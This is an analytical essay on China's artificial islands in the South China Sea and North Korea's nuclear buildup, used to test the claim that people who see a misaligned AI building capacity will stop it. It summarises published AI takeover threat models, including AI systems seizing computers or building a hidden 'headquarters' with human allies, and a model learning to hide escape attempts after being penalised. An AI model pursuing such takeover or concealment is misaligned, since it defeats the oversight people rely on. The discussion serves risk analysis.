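# Buildups watched in real time but not stopped: China's artificial islands, North Korea's arsenal and what they imply for AI

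## What does it mean to see a buildup and not counter it?

In late 2013 China began piling dredged sand onto seven reefs it held in the Spratly Islands, a South China Sea archipelago that six governments claim in whole or in part. The campaign created about 3,200 acres of land, according to Radio Free Asia's *Imagery shows China still building on Subi Reef in South China Sea*, and three of the new islands have airfields fit for military aircraft. Satellites photographed the work as it happened. For a hearing on 13 May 2015, the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2015) had slides of one reef, Fiery Cross, on 31 May 2014, 14 February 2015 and 17 April 2015. The newest picture was less than four weeks old, but the building continued.

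North Korea's nuclear programme is a similar but longer case. It produced an arsenal over four decades, although its opponents knew of the main steps. Foreign governments objected to both buildups, negotiated and tried to impose penalties, but China still got its runways and North Korea its warheads. This matters for artificial intelligence because a common reassurance about it assumes the opposite, that people who see a dangerous capacity growing will stop it in time.

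### Terms

A buildup is growth in physical or technical capacity that would give its holder more power in a later conflict. China's runways in the Spratly Islands are an example, because China had no airstrip there before and its Hainan Province is about 500 miles away.

Observability is how well outsiders can tell whether a buildup is happening, how large it is and what it is for. They may learn these three things years apart. In the Spratlys, it was clear early on that work was under way, and people outside spy agencies could watch it. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *Occupation and Island Building*, a public database from a Washington research group, has satellite imagery of more than 90 outposts that five governments have built in the South China Sea. Smith, Cornillon and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of Environmental Changes Caused by Chinese Island-Building*, used satellite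 images of Mischief Reef to study how the dredging affected the marine environment.

Observers took longer to recognize the scale of China's construction. Every government with outposts in the Spratlys had built something there since 2002, and one of the four features in *Before and After*, the same research group's comparison of sites with heavy recent construction, was an island held by Taiwan. Observers could therefore learn little from news that China was dredging too until they could measure the work. Vietnam had made 120 acres of new land by 2016, under 4 per cent of the Chinese total. *Countering Coercion in Maritime Asia* (2017), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the think tank that runs the imagery project, dates the growth of international criticism to when the size of the Chinese works became clear.

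The islands' purpose became clear last. A commentary in War on the Rocks complained separately about China's conspicuous construction and its secrecy about its plans. Between June and September 2015, Chinese leaders said they did not intend to militarise the islands. In February 2017, The Japan Times (2017) reported that new images showed nearly finished buildings that looked like housings for surface-to-air missiles, eight on each of the three largest islands. Analysts estimated that their construction had begun in autumn 2016.

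Countering a buildup means halting it, reversing it, or neutralising it by removing the advantage it gives while it stays in place. Protesting a buildup or making it more expensive does not count. When the US Navy began sailing near some of the new islands in October 2015, Chinese ships shadowed the patrols and Beijing complained about them, but the patrols did not remove any of the runways.

A fait accompli is a gain that one side makes before the other can resist, so that the other side must either accept it or fight to undo it. A finished island with a garrison is an example, because blocking further shipments of sand would not remove it. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand without a major war, stresses that this shifts the burden of escalation to the state defending the old situation, which now has to start the fight. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis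 in interstate coercion and crisis*, collected data on land grabs since 1918 and found that states win territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening a rival until it hands the territory over. According to the Dickey Center notice *Dan Altman* (2026), his later book, *Taking Territory*, argues that large conquests have waned since 1945 while small seizures have persisted.

Salami tactics are the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, each too small to be worth a fight. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling gives the example of a child told by his parents not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no step is clearly worse than the one his parents have just let pass. The 2021 article counts the Spratly construction as an instance. The fit is imperfect, because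 3,200 acres of new land is easy to notice. The provocation stayed small because China built only on reefs it already occupied, so the campaign itself took no outpost from anyone and no single day of dredging looked like an attack.

Gray zone action is coercion that stays below the level that would trigger an armed response, such as pressing a claim at sea with coast guard ships instead of warships. *Salami Tactics* describes "gray zone" as an umbrella term too broad to guide policy, and CSIS quotes a US general, Eric Olson, who finds it hard to name a conflict outside the gray zone. Altman uses "gray areas" more narrowly, to mean weak spots in a warning that a challenger can exploit without openly violating it.

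A warning line, or red line, is a level of activity or capability at which the watcher has said it will act. US officials drew one in early 2016, when they threatened military escalation if China tried to build on Scarborough Shoal, another disputed reef. The closest equivalent for the Spratlys was a declaration that China and its South-East Asian neighbours signed in 2002. It called for restraint, including not settling uninhabited features, but it did not mention building on occupied ones, it was not legally binding, and no government had attached a penalty to violating it. Two-thirds of the land grabs in Altman's data targeted a gray area, such as an island between two countries or an unclear stretch of border.

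### The ladder of responses

CSIS sorts US tools for countering maritime coercion by type: military, paramilitary, diplomatic, economic, legal and informational. Sorting responses by how much they risk war is more useful for comparing cases.

| Rung | Response | What the watcher does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protest | Objects in public, publishes evidence, cuts back official contacts | The first critical joint statement on the islands by ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states |
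| 2 | Talks and law | Proposes a freeze, bargains, goes to a tribunal | The US and Philippine call in 2014 for all claimants to stop building |
| 3 | Sanctions | Restricts trade, finance or particular firms | US measures against North Korea and Iran |
| 4 | Presence and threat | Sends forces and lets the builder think they may fight | The US carrier group in the South China Sea in early 2016 |
| 5 | Blockade | Cuts off supplies and waits | President Truman's stop on supplies to the French army in 1945 |
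| 6 | Force | Destroys, disables or seizes the capacity | An air strike on a half-built plant |

The sixth rung includes preventive action, which is force or sabotage that a state uses now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later.

A response higher on the escalation ladder is riskier but not necessarily more effective. In June 1945, French troops occupied a province in northern Italy against Allied plans and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. No shots were fired, and Schelling reports that the message worked because the French depended completely on those supplies. The October 2015 patrols sent warships near China's artificial islands but undid nothing, because a ship sailing past a runway does not deprive China of anything it needs to keep the runway.

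Schelling's account of blockade also explains why watchers like the middle of the ladder. An invasion is sudden and forces the other side to respond, whereas a blockade hurts nobody on its first day and leaves the other side to decide whether to hold out or give way. The drawback is that this kind of pressure works slowly. It can stop a slow buildup, but a fast builder may finish while the watcher is still waiting for the pressure to work.

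Watchers can also escalate in another field, such as by answering dredging with measures against the builder's trade or reputation. CSIS noted in 2017 that US policymakers had so far avoided putting Chinese interests at risk in other fields. One proposal in its study was to threaten sanctions on companies that took part in the island building. The study also acknowledged that such measures usually hurt both sides, and that threats to punish are less credible than an evident ability to prevent.

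The claim that watchers "never countered" these buildups is false if it means that nobody responded. In the Spratlys, the Philippines and the United States exposed the dredging and called for a freeze, ASEAN criticised it, an international tribunal ruled in 2016 against the legal basis of some of it, and the US Navy sailed past the islands. But after the proposed freeze failed, China sped up and started on its three largest islands. A US commander said in 2022 that the missile arsenals, hangars and radars on those three appeared complete, and in December 2025 Stars and Stripes (2025) reported new radar sites and antenna fields on the same reefs. Green and Hicks, two of the people behind the CSIS study, fairly wrote when introducing it that the United States and its partners had "struggled to develop effective counters".

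"Never" would also be wrong because China did not reclaim land at Scarborough Shoal after the American threats over it in 2016. This is weaker evidence of deterrence than it looks, since it depends on whether China was about to build, but it is enough to rule out a simple law that visible buildups always go ahead.

### The argument from visibility to safety

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that such systems could one day overpower humans, and *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) is an early and detailed account of how. Karnofsky imagines a large population of AI systems working together. They might break into computer systems around the world until they could control or disable most of the equipment that people own, or they might acquire their own property, an "AI headquarters", and build military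 equipment there.

Among the objections he says he hears most often is that people would see warning signs and "nip it in the bud". He gives the objection as a single question. Written out for the case of construction, it has six steps:

1. A misaligned AI that set out to overpower humans would need weapons or other capacity that it does not control at the start.
2. It could get this capacity by seizing what already exists or by building something new.
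3. Building is slower than seizing and leaves more for outsiders to see, such as sites, purchases and machinery.
4. So humans would notice a buildup while they could still stop it at a bearable cost.
5. *Humans who notice a dangerous buildup in time will act, and will stop it.*
6. So the building route fails, and the danger that remains is seizure.

China's islands and North Korea's arsenal test step 5. The argument depends on this step as much as on the claims about speed and visibility, but it tends to get less attention. A watcher can believe a warning and still not decide to act on it. The warning-response gap is the distance between that belief and the decision to act, and step 5 amounts to the claim that this gap will be small for AI.

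In his direct answer to the objection, Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in civil wars and revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. He supports this analogy with no specific cases, and it bears mostly on step 4. If the AI systems behave well until they can win, the signs come only after the point of no return, when nobody can stop the buildup without unbearable losses. The analogy does not cover what people would do with signs that came years early.

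His appendix, which he calls speculative, gets closer. Human allies might officially own an AI headquarters, which would make it hard for the authorities to detect the danger and respond. People might see that the systems there were gathering resources and wanted autonomy while "the full scale and nature of the threat" stayed ambiguous. In the terms above, the buildup's existence would be observable, but its scale and purpose much less so. He adds that the headquarters might gain enough destructive power that humans would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. Step 5 could then fail even with clear satellite pictures.

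Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), observes that discussions of how likely a takeover is often end up being about how people would respond to warning signs. She deliberately sets that question aside by assuming that companies race ahead and take only basic precautions, and she says her reason for assuming this is not that she believes it. Her conclusion that a takeover is then more likely than not is therefore not evidence that people would ignore warning signs. She does say in passing that she is less optimistic than the many safety researchers who hope developers will pause once their systems become dangerous, because she expects somebody to race on and everyone else to feel pressure to keep up.

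She also describes a response that could make matters worse. Suppose a company catches its model trying to escape human control and trains it with penalties for that behaviour. The easiest thing for the model to learn is to avoid anything that humans could catch and punish later. It becomes more patient and researchers see fewer warning signs, so the company's response has mainly reduced its own ability to detect the problem.

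Step 5 is a claim about the people watching a buildup, so the record of how people responded to past buildups is relevant to it. For the claim to hold, governments must reliably stop the buildups they can see, because a buildup that ends with humans losing control needs only one occasion on which nobody acts. But nobody in Washington thought that a runway on Fiery Cross Reef would end American self-government, and people may move faster against something that threatens everyone.

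## How did China build islands in full view, and what was done about it?

When China occupied its first reefs in the Spratlys in 1988, other governments already held all the larger islands, so it took six half-submerged reefs and rocks. It added Mischief Reef in 1994. China's later island-building on these seven reefs is one of the nine cases in a 2017 CSIS study. CSIS notes that before the island-building began, China held less land in the archipelago than any claimant except Brunei. By then, China had put up piers, radio towers, gun positions and a few multistorey buildings.

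The first public sign of larger plans came in 2012, when the China State Shipbuilding Corporation posted computer-generated images of an artificial island on its website. They showed a runway, a small port, fuel tanks, greenhouses and private cars on top of a coral reef. The company later took the images down as "too sensitive", and the press paid no attention to them until 2014. Chinese maritime experts have since said that several groups had been drafting such plans for years, and that Beijing had held back to avoid controversy. The images did not show that Beijing had decided to build, but they were a fair guide to what followed.

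### Four small reefs, September 2013 to June 2014

The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Land Reclamation in the South China Sea*, a June 2015 briefing for US lawmakers, dates the start of China's island building to September 2013, while CSIS dates it to late 2013. The movements of one ship, the *Tianjing*, explain the difference. The *Tianjing*, the largest dredger of its type in Asia, reached Cuarteron Reef on 9 September 2013 and stayed almost three weeks without making any land. It arrived at Johnson South Reef on 17 December and began piling up sand there. *High Tensions over Low-Tide Elevations in the South China Sea* (Liang, 2016) dates the first activity to September but counts acreage from December.

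The same ship was one reason the islands were built so quickly. Its rotating cutter breaks up the seabed at depths of up to 100 feet, and a floating pipe carries about 160,000 cubic feet of sand, rock and seawater onto the reef every hour. The *Tianjing* has its own engines, so it could shuttle between reefs without a tug. By 3 March 2014 it had made 27 acres of land at Johnson South in less than three months. It went on to Cuarteron and Hughes Reefs the same month and to Gaven Reef on 22 May.

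Outsiders saw only parts of this at a time. Researchers worked out the dredger's route from the position signals that ships broadcast. A commercial satellite photographed Johnson South on 22 January 2014, when the work there was well advanced, and a Philippine reconnaissance aircraft did so on 25 February. According to some reports, Manila knew as early as December 2013. It sent Beijing its first diplomatic protest on 4 April, by which time the dredger had worked at three reefs. The protest covered only one of them, and Philippine officials may not have known about the others.

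The wider public found out in May, when the Philippine government released its photographs. Government sources put the new land at Johnson South at 74 acres, nearly three times the true figure. The foreign secretary suggested that China might build an airstrip there, but the Philippine defence department doubted it. Over the next few weeks observers found the other three sites. Within six months of the start of construction, people who followed the subject knew where China was building, but they had a poor idea of how much and could only guess why.

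CSIS's figures for all seven reefs put this opening round in proportion:

| Reef | Dredging began | New land by 2016 (acres) | Runway (feet) | Natural state, according to the 2016 tribunal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson South | December 2013 | 27 | none | Rock |
| Cuarteron | March 2014 | 57 | none | Rock |
| Hughes | March 2014 | 19 | none | Under water at high tide |
| Gaven | May or June 2014 | 37 | none | Rock |
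| Fiery Cross | August 2014 | 677 | 9,850 | Rock |
| Subi | January 2015 | 976 | 10,663 | Under water at high tide |
| Mischief | January 2015 | 1,379 | 8,861 | Under water at high tide |

These add up to 3,172 acres. Slightly higher measurements for Subi and Mischief, which CSIS also quotes, would bring the total to about 3,240.

### The failed freeze and the three large islands

In June 2014 Chinese experts said Beijing was planning to turn Fiery Cross into a full artificial island with an airstrip and a port. According to press reports, the Philippine government concluded that the next dredging would be at Fiery Cross or Subi, a forecast that proved correct about two months later. But a spokesperson for the Philippine president had said the country would not answer provocation with military action and would rely on diplomacy and the courts.

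The main diplomatic effort was a proposed freeze. On 16 June the Philippine foreign secretary, Albert del Rosario, called on every claimant to stop building. The same day, Vietnam demanded that China stop building and withdraw from the islands, but did not offer to halt its own work. On 11 July a US official, Michael Fuchs, proposed an American version, under which claimants would not set up new outposts, seize each other's, or do construction that would "fundamentally change the nature, size, or capabilities" of existing ones. Routine maintenance could continue. The freeze would be voluntary, and the claimants would settle its details among themselves.

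China answered that other claimants had been building for years. In early August a Chinese official dismissed the reports of an airfield at Fiery Cross and described the work as "small and necessary construction, to raise living conditions on the islands". The foreign ministers of ASEAN and its partners began their annual meeting on 8 August, the same day a commercial satellite photographed a Chinese dredger at work on Fiery Cross. The US Secretary of State, John Kerry, pressed for the freeze, but the chairman's statement did not mention land reclamation, and ASEAN's secretary-general said the group had not discussed the American proposal.

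When the proposal failed, China had built about 140 of its eventual 3,172 acres, or 4 per cent, and had no runway in the Spratlys. Foreign governments had noticed the buildup, had a good idea of what was coming next and had proposed a plan that would have prevented nearly all of it. If people who notice a buildup in time will stop it, they should have stopped this one in the summer of 2014.

Fiery Cross had three dredgers by September and at least six by November. That month satellite images of the work made international headlines, and on 22 November the Pentagon confirmed that China seemed to be working towards an airstrip and asked it to stop. Images from 25 January 2015 show dredgers at Subi and Mischief. At least two dozen worked at Mischief. The Philippines disclosed these projects over the following weeks. On 20 May the US Navy took a CNN crew on a surveillance flight past the islands,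 and a Chinese navy radio operator warned the aircraft off eight times. Ten days later the US defence secretary, Ashton Carter, said that China had made more than 2,000 acres of land in 18 months, more than all the other claimants had made in the history of the region.

China announced on 16 June 2015 that reclamation on some of the reefs would be finished within days and that it would then put up buildings. In August its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the ASEAN meeting "China has stopped" and invited doubters to take a plane and see who was still building. Satellite pictures at the time showed that China was still dredging. The work continued at Mischief into September and at Subi into October, and added more than 100 acres.

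### Xi's statement and the weapons

On 25 September 2015 Xi Jinping stood beside Barack Obama in Washington and said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratlys. Many people have since quoted this as a broken promise, but CSIS reads it more narrowly, because Xi stated an intention rather than a promise, spoke only of the Spratlys, and did not define "militarization". At a briefing soon afterwards, the Chinese foreign ministry suggested that a limited number of defensive military facilities would be consistent with his statement.

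In early 2016, the press learned that China had sent anti-aircraft missiles to the Paracel Islands, an archipelago further north, and critics said Xi's statement no longer held. Paal (2016), in *Obama Tests China's Xi on South China Sea*, defends Xi on this point because he had not mentioned the Paracels and China had deployed missiles there before.

The military equipment in the Spratlys themselves is harder to explain away. US officials had seen two mobile artillery pieces on one of the new islands in May 2015, four months before Xi spoke. China was building a high-frequency radar on Cuarteron by early 2016, and a Chinese air force plane landed at Fiery Cross that April, officially to collect three sick workers. The missile shelters on the three largest islands followed within months, and the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI) now lists anti-aircraft and anti-ship missile facilities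 on those islands, along with underground storage and electronic warfare equipment. CSIS's inventory of the seven reefs lists guns or weapons positions on six of them. Because nobody had agreed on what would count as militarisation, foreign governments could not point to any single step as the violation.

### What each response could change

The Philippines had filed four protests by mid-June 2014 and sent another in February 2015. These put Manila's objection on record, so China could not later claim that the Philippines had accepted the works. The protests and photographs also made China explain itself. It cited living conditions in August 2014 and search and rescue by November. It gave its first detailed account on 9 April 2015, hours after the release of new satellite images, and this time mentioned "necessary defense". CSIS sees China's June announcement that some dredging would end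 as another attempt to calm the criticism. Exposure clearly changed China's explanations, but there is little sign that it changed the construction, since the islands kept growing as the explanations became fuller.

The proposed freeze came early enough that it could have changed a great deal, but it depended on the consent of China, the government it was meant to restrain. China would have given up three runways in return for similar restraint by rivals whose projects were much smaller. Wang Yi said he might endorse the idea if Manila dropped its case at an international tribunal, but Manila continued the case.

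US naval patrols began after the dredging was over. On 27 October 2015, the destroyer USS *Lassen* passed within 12 nautical miles of Subi. A state can claim a territorial sea of that width around its land, but generally not around a reef that, like Subi, is naturally under water at high tide. The patrol could therefore have disputed that Subi had a territorial sea at all. Instead, the *Lassen* kept its fire-control radars off and flew no helicopters, as a US warship would in waters that the US accepts as another country's. The Pentagon took two months to explain why. Subi lies close to a natural sandbank that probably does have a territorial sea, and the law allows a state to measure that sea from the reef. The patrol had therefore challenged only China's demand that foreign warships ask permission or give notice before entering. On the same trip, the *Lassen* also passed features held by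 Vietnam and the Philippines without notifying them. One official said that the Obama administration wanted to assert its rights without "poking the Chinese in the eye".

A patrol of this kind can keep a sea lane open by preventing a demand for permission from becoming accepted practice. China let the ships through, so in that sense the patrols worked. But after a second destroyer passed Fiery Cross in May 2016, China's foreign ministry said the patrols only justified its defences there.

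The tribunal ruled in July 2016, in a case the Philippines had brought before the dredging started. China refused to take part. According to CSIS's summary of the award, three of the seven reefs were naturally above water only at low tide, and the other four were rocks, which have a territorial sea but no wider economic rights. Building on a reef cannot improve its legal status. Mischief Reef, the largest of the new islands, lies inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls resources and the construction of artificial islands. An island like Mischief can have at most a 500-metre safety zone.

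This removed a legal advantage China might have hoped to gain from the islands. Lawyers had worried that the sand would bury the evidence of what each reef had originally been. But the tribunal had no way to make China leave, and the runways remained just as usable after the ruling. The Lowy Institute's *China is remaking the South China Sea with a return to island-building* (2026) describes a growing gap between legal rules and physical control, and concludes that legal argument and protest are unlikely to work on their own.

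Slow military responses came closest to neutralising the islands. Vietnam received submarines from Russia. In May 2015 the United States announced a five-year, $425 million programme to help South-East Asian countries watch and patrol their waters, and by early 2016 it had arranged access for its forces to five Philippine air force sites. These measures reduce the advantage China's bases give it in a crisis, but they would not have stopped China from building any of them.

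### Why did nobody try to stop the dredging?

Observers have offered many reasons for the restraint, and the dates help to sort them.

The United States takes no position on who owns the Spratlys, so its officials objected to how China was acting without saying whether it should be there. The *Lassen*'s even-handed route reflects this neutrality. But neutrality explains the form of the American response better than its weakness, because the US government threatened military escalation at Scarborough Shoal in 2016 even though ownership of that shoal is also disputed.

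The law was also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service found the legality of the works hard to judge in 2015, because a state may extend land that it owns and the ownership of these reefs was unresolved. CSIS concludes that most of China's building was no more illegal than its neighbours', apart from the damage to the marine environment and the work at Mischief Reef. The legal case against China was already strongest at Mischief a year and a half before the tribunal confirmed it, yet China built its largest island there without facing a tougher response than elsewhere. So clearer law might have improved the protests, but it probably would not have stopped the dredging.

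Other claimants' building is a better explanation. Vietnam had the most to gain from a freeze, but a freeze would have restricted its own construction too. It called for China to stop in June 2014 and again in January 2015, each time without offering to stop itself. When Carter raised the freeze with his Vietnamese counterpart in mid-2015, Vietnam again refused to be bound by it and said its own work was only to prevent erosion. CSIS cites both Vietnam's construction and Chinese pressure as reasons ASEAN never endorsed the freeze.

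China had small holdings beforehand, so its first island building looked like catching up. According to Liang, Vietnam, Malaysia, the Philippines and Taiwan had together built 172 acres over 40 years, and China built about 140 at its first four reefs. An observer could reasonably see it that way for about half a year, until August 2014. The 677 acres at Fiery Cross went well beyond catching up, and newspapers had reported the plans for them before the work started.

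ASEAN was divided throughout. Its May 2014 statement, issued under a host with close ties to Beijing, did not name China or mention the dredging. In April 2015 its leaders said that reclamation had "eroded trust and confidence", still without naming anyone. Liang writes that ASEAN called for a halt to reclamation in August 2015, but CSIS's more detailed account records only another appeal for self-restraint. A united ASEAN would have done China more diplomatic damage, but it is much less clear that this would have stopped the island-building, since China was willing to put up with so much else, including losing a court case.

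The United States had other matters to negotiate with China. In November 2014, when Fiery Cross made headlines, Obama was in Beijing to conclude agreements on climate and on avoiding military accidents. Xi made his state visit to the United States in September 2015, and the first patrol came a month after he left. The timing is consistent with Washington protecting these talks, but that evidence is circumstantial. CSIS explains the earlier lack of patrols more directly, saying that the US government feared unnecessary escalation.

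The military and the White House also seem to have disagreed. In March 2015 Admiral Harry Harris, then commander of the US Pacific Fleet, described China's island-building as "a great wall of sand". The Pentagon was considering patrols that spring. In September officials admitted to the Senate that no US ship had gone within 12 nautical miles of a Chinese-held feature in the Spratlys since 2012. In early October Pentagon leaks about a coming patrol multiplied, though the president had not yet decided. The disagreement seems real, but it was about patrolling near the islands, not stopping their construction. If the Pentagon had got its way in the spring, a destroyer would have sailed past the islands while they were still half-built.

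The simplest remaining explanation is that the United States had no clear way to stop the works directly short of military intervention, as the Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2015. Every other option it listed would have made building less attractive to China but left the decision with China. CSIS found that no country in the region appears to have seriously considered force, partly because China's neighbours lacked the means. It also blames the speed of the works and the time observers needed to grasp their scale. This explanation fits the first four reefs better than the three that mattered most, because Manila expected the dredging at Fiery Cross before it started. CSIS thinks a firmer line early on might have deterred China, but nobody tried one, so this is hard to check.

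### China's case, and the case for leaving the islands alone

China says that the reefs are its territory and that it may build on them. In March 2015 Wang Yi compared the construction to building "in our own yard". Chinese writers add that China, unlike its rivals, had shown restraint. By their count, Vietnam occupied 29 features in the Spratlys to China's seven, four other claimants had airfields there before China did, and rival claimants had drilled 1,380 oil wells in the South China Sea while China had drilled none. On this view, China stopped relying on diplomatic protest because it had failed, much as it later failed the Philippines.

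Some of this is true. CSIS counts 27 Vietnamese features and agrees that every other claimant with outposts had an airstrip. China also has international responsibility for sea rescue in a large part of the area, and it did build lighthouses. CSIS adds that China may have felt its position weakening as the Philippines went to court and negotiated to give US forces access to its bases. But the argument fails on scale, because China did not need 3,000 acres and three runways for fighter jets to match rivals who had made 172 acres between them. The assurances about small improvements to living conditions also came just as the dredger reached Fiery Cross.

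Another argument is that the United States was right not to do more. Paal wrote in March 2016 that two major powers were letting their relations revolve around islands "of truly marginal material significance". Each side saw its own moves as defensive and the other's as a threat, so each step invited another. He wanted offers of restraint, such as no new Chinese landfills in exchange for fewer new American deployments. The bases' military weaknesses partly support his view. According to the Congressional Research Service, they stand on sand behind seawalls that an enemy could breach, their key buildings are close together, and they would be hard to resupply in a war. US forces could probably destroy them, which makes preventing their construction less urgent.

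The same briefing explains why that answer is incomplete. Attacking the islands would take time and weapons that US forces would need elsewhere in the first days of a war, and it would be much harder for South-East Asian navies than for the US Navy. Most of the islands' value also comes in peacetime, when nobody will attack them and China's coast guard and fishing fleets can use them to rest and refuel close to disputed waters.

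This is still unsettled after ten years. The Straits Times' *China bolsters South China Sea push with new island runway*, an AFP report from November 2026, quotes Harrison Pretat of CSIS as saying that the South-East Asian claimants have still largely kept their outposts and their access to offshore resources. That is a better outcome than many feared in 2015. The same report describes years of confrontations between Chinese and Philippine ships, some of which caused collisions and injuries.

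### Antelope Reef: a second trial

In October 2025 China began major dredging at Antelope Reef, which had been one of its smallest outposts in the Paracels. According to AMTI, this was China's first significant island building in the South China Sea since 2017. China has held all of the Paracels since 1974, when it drove out South Vietnamese forces, but Vietnam and Taiwan still claim them.

This makes it a useful repeat of the Spratly case. In 2014 governments could say they had never seen island building like this, but by 2025 they had a complete example, with dates and pictures, of how China turns a reef into an air base.

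The public found out sooner this time. Damien Symon, who tracks military sites from public satellite images, spotted signs of work in December and drew attention to them in early January, about three months after the dredging began. At Johnson South, it had taken about five months. AMTI soon measured roughly 1,490 acres of new land, compared with 1,504 at Mischief Reef. It also found that one side of the island had an unusually straight edge more than 11,000 feet long, which it called perfect for an airstrip. *Is China's island-building push at Antelope Reef nearing the finish line?* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Antelope was already China's biggest outpost in the Paracels by July.

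AsiaOne's *China completes first stage of work at disputed South China Sea reef* (2026) reports that satellite images from 19 July showed a 680-metre wharf in the new harbour and that the dredgers had left. PortNews' *China completes 1,458-acre island reclamation with deep-water harbour in South China Sea* gives a later AMTI measurement, slightly smaller than the first, and reports digging along the straight edge but no paving. The Straits Times' *Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea* (2026), a Reuters report, describes clearer evidence in images from 25 September, which showed grading, piles of gravel and cranes compacting the ground for a full-scale runway. Ben Lewis, who runs a public database on the Chinese military, expected the first landing by mid-2027 and said of the builders, "They've had 10 years to get faster at this". He had not yet seen digging for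 the ammunition and fuel stores that a base of this size would need.

China's explanation has barely changed since 2014. In March 2026 its foreign ministry called the work "necessary construction" to improve living conditions and the local economy, and state media have mentioned weather forecasting and scientific research. China has not acknowledged that it is building a military base.

The responses have been milder than those of 2014 and 2015. Cebu Daily News' *China turns Antelope Reef into massive regional power base* reports that Vietnam said in March it had made representations to China, and that China replied that the Paracels are its territory and "there is no dispute about it". In late August, when the island was already complete, Vietnam called the work "completely illegal" and demanded that it stop at once. Australia's defence minister said in October that China's military buildup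 was creating a "condition of pressure" in South-East Asia, though the remark was not only about this reef. The AFP report of November names only these two governments as having objected. Pretat told AFP that international pushback had been "far less than might be expected", partly because other crises were distracting people.

Earlier and better information did not produce a stronger response at Antelope, which counts against CSIS's suggestion that slow recognition was a large part of the problem in 2014. But the stakes also differ. China already had a runway in the Paracels, on Woody Island, and no rival has an outpost there to defend. AMTI expected Antelope to bring "incremental, rather than monumental" gains, while Lewis thinks it could become one of the Chinese military's most important sites in the South China Sea, because it is well placed for a war over Taiwan and easier to defend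 than the Spratlys. If AMTI is right, governments may have kept quiet because they judged that one more runway there was not worth a quarrel, and Antelope is then weaker evidence of how they would treat a larger threat.

Vietnam's most substantial response to China has been to build islands of its own. This work was still small in November 2016, when Space War's *Vietnam extends runway on island claimed by China* (2016) reported that Vietnam had lengthened its runway on Spratly Island from under 2,500 feet to 3,300. Vietnam's artificial land grew from 120 acres in 2016 to about 2,771 acres by spring 2026, including 534 acres added in the previous year, according to AMTI. Vietnam now has 15 harbours in the Spratlys, 11 of them built after 2020. In early 2025 it seemed to be catching up with China, but China's building at Antelope Reef has since raised the Chinese total to about 5,460 acres.

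Vietnam's island building does more to offset China's advantage than any protest has, but it has destroyed about 4,120 acres of reef, two-thirds as much as China has. It is also another visible buildup that went ahead despite a rival's claims, and it makes a general ban on island building even harder to agree on than it was in 2014. AMTI expects Vietnam's new bases to change conditions in the South China Sea more than Antelope will, unless China expands other islands or installs something very different there. The bases will have their full effect only when Vietnamese forces start operating from them.

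## How did North Korea build a nuclear arsenal while the world watched?

China did most of its dredging in the Spratlys in about two years. North Korea began building its first reactor suited to bomb-making in 1979 and did not test a bomb until 2006, so its opponents had much longer to respond. They tried more kinds of response than anyone did in the South China Sea, including inspections, sanctions, fuel shipments, threats of war and meetings between heads of state. One of these efforts stopped plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea still ended up with around 50 warheads by the most common estimate, and up to three times as many by a South Korean one.

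### Two routes to a bomb

To make a plutonium bomb, a state runs a reactor on uranium fuel and then reprocesses the used fuel, dissolving it to extract the plutonium formed inside. To make a uranium bomb, it feeds uranium gas through cascades, linked groups of fast-spinning centrifuges, until the gas contains enough of the rare isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion.

A reactor is easier to see than a centrifuge hall for enriching uranium because it produces a lot of heat, which has to escape through a cooling tower or into a river. Reprocessing leaves signs too. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) links steam at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, to several stages of reprocessing. A centrifuge hall needs far less cooling and can look like an ordinary factory from above. When CSIS (2026)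 studied a new building at Yongbyon this April, its analysts saw vehicles and groups of people around it but still qualified their assessment with "if it is intended for uranium enrichment".

### Yongbyon and the crisis of 1993–94

North Korea's first plutonium reactor had an electrical output of only five megawatts. It could run on natural uranium, so North Korea did not need to enrich its fuel (Wertz, 2018, *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*). In 1985, under Soviet pressure, North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. But it did not sign the inspection agreement the treaty requires, and said it would accept inspections only if the United States withdrew the nuclear weapons it had kept in South Korea since 1958. By the late 1980s, North Korea was running a reprocessing plant and building two larger reactors.

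The first attempt to deal with this went fairly well. In 1991 the United States announced it would withdraw its nuclear weapons from South Korea, and the two allies called off their yearly military exercise. North and South Korea promised each other not to make nuclear weapons, enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. North Korea then let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

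The inspectors found that North Korea's declaration did not match their measurements. North Korea might have secretly made enough plutonium for one or two bombs between 1989 and 1991. In early 1993 the inspectors asked for a special inspection of suspect sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In talks, the United States persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal, but in 1994 it began taking used fuel out of the reactor, the last step before reprocessing. By then, foreign governments knew where the programme was and roughly how much plutonium the fuel could yield, but not whether North Korea already had a bomb.

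The Clinton administration considered tough sanctions and a military strike. A strike had a better technical chance of success then than it ever would again, because the reactor, its fuel and the reprocessing plant were all at Yongbyon. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later wrote that the Pentagon had a detailed plan for attacking the site and was confident it would work. But a strike could not have destroyed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated and hidden.

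The greater danger was to Seoul, which lies within artillery range of the border. Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas* reports that American commanders that spring forecast 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a new Korean war. Perry kept the strike in reserve and preferred sanctions backed by more troops. But North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, so they carried some of the same risk as a strike.

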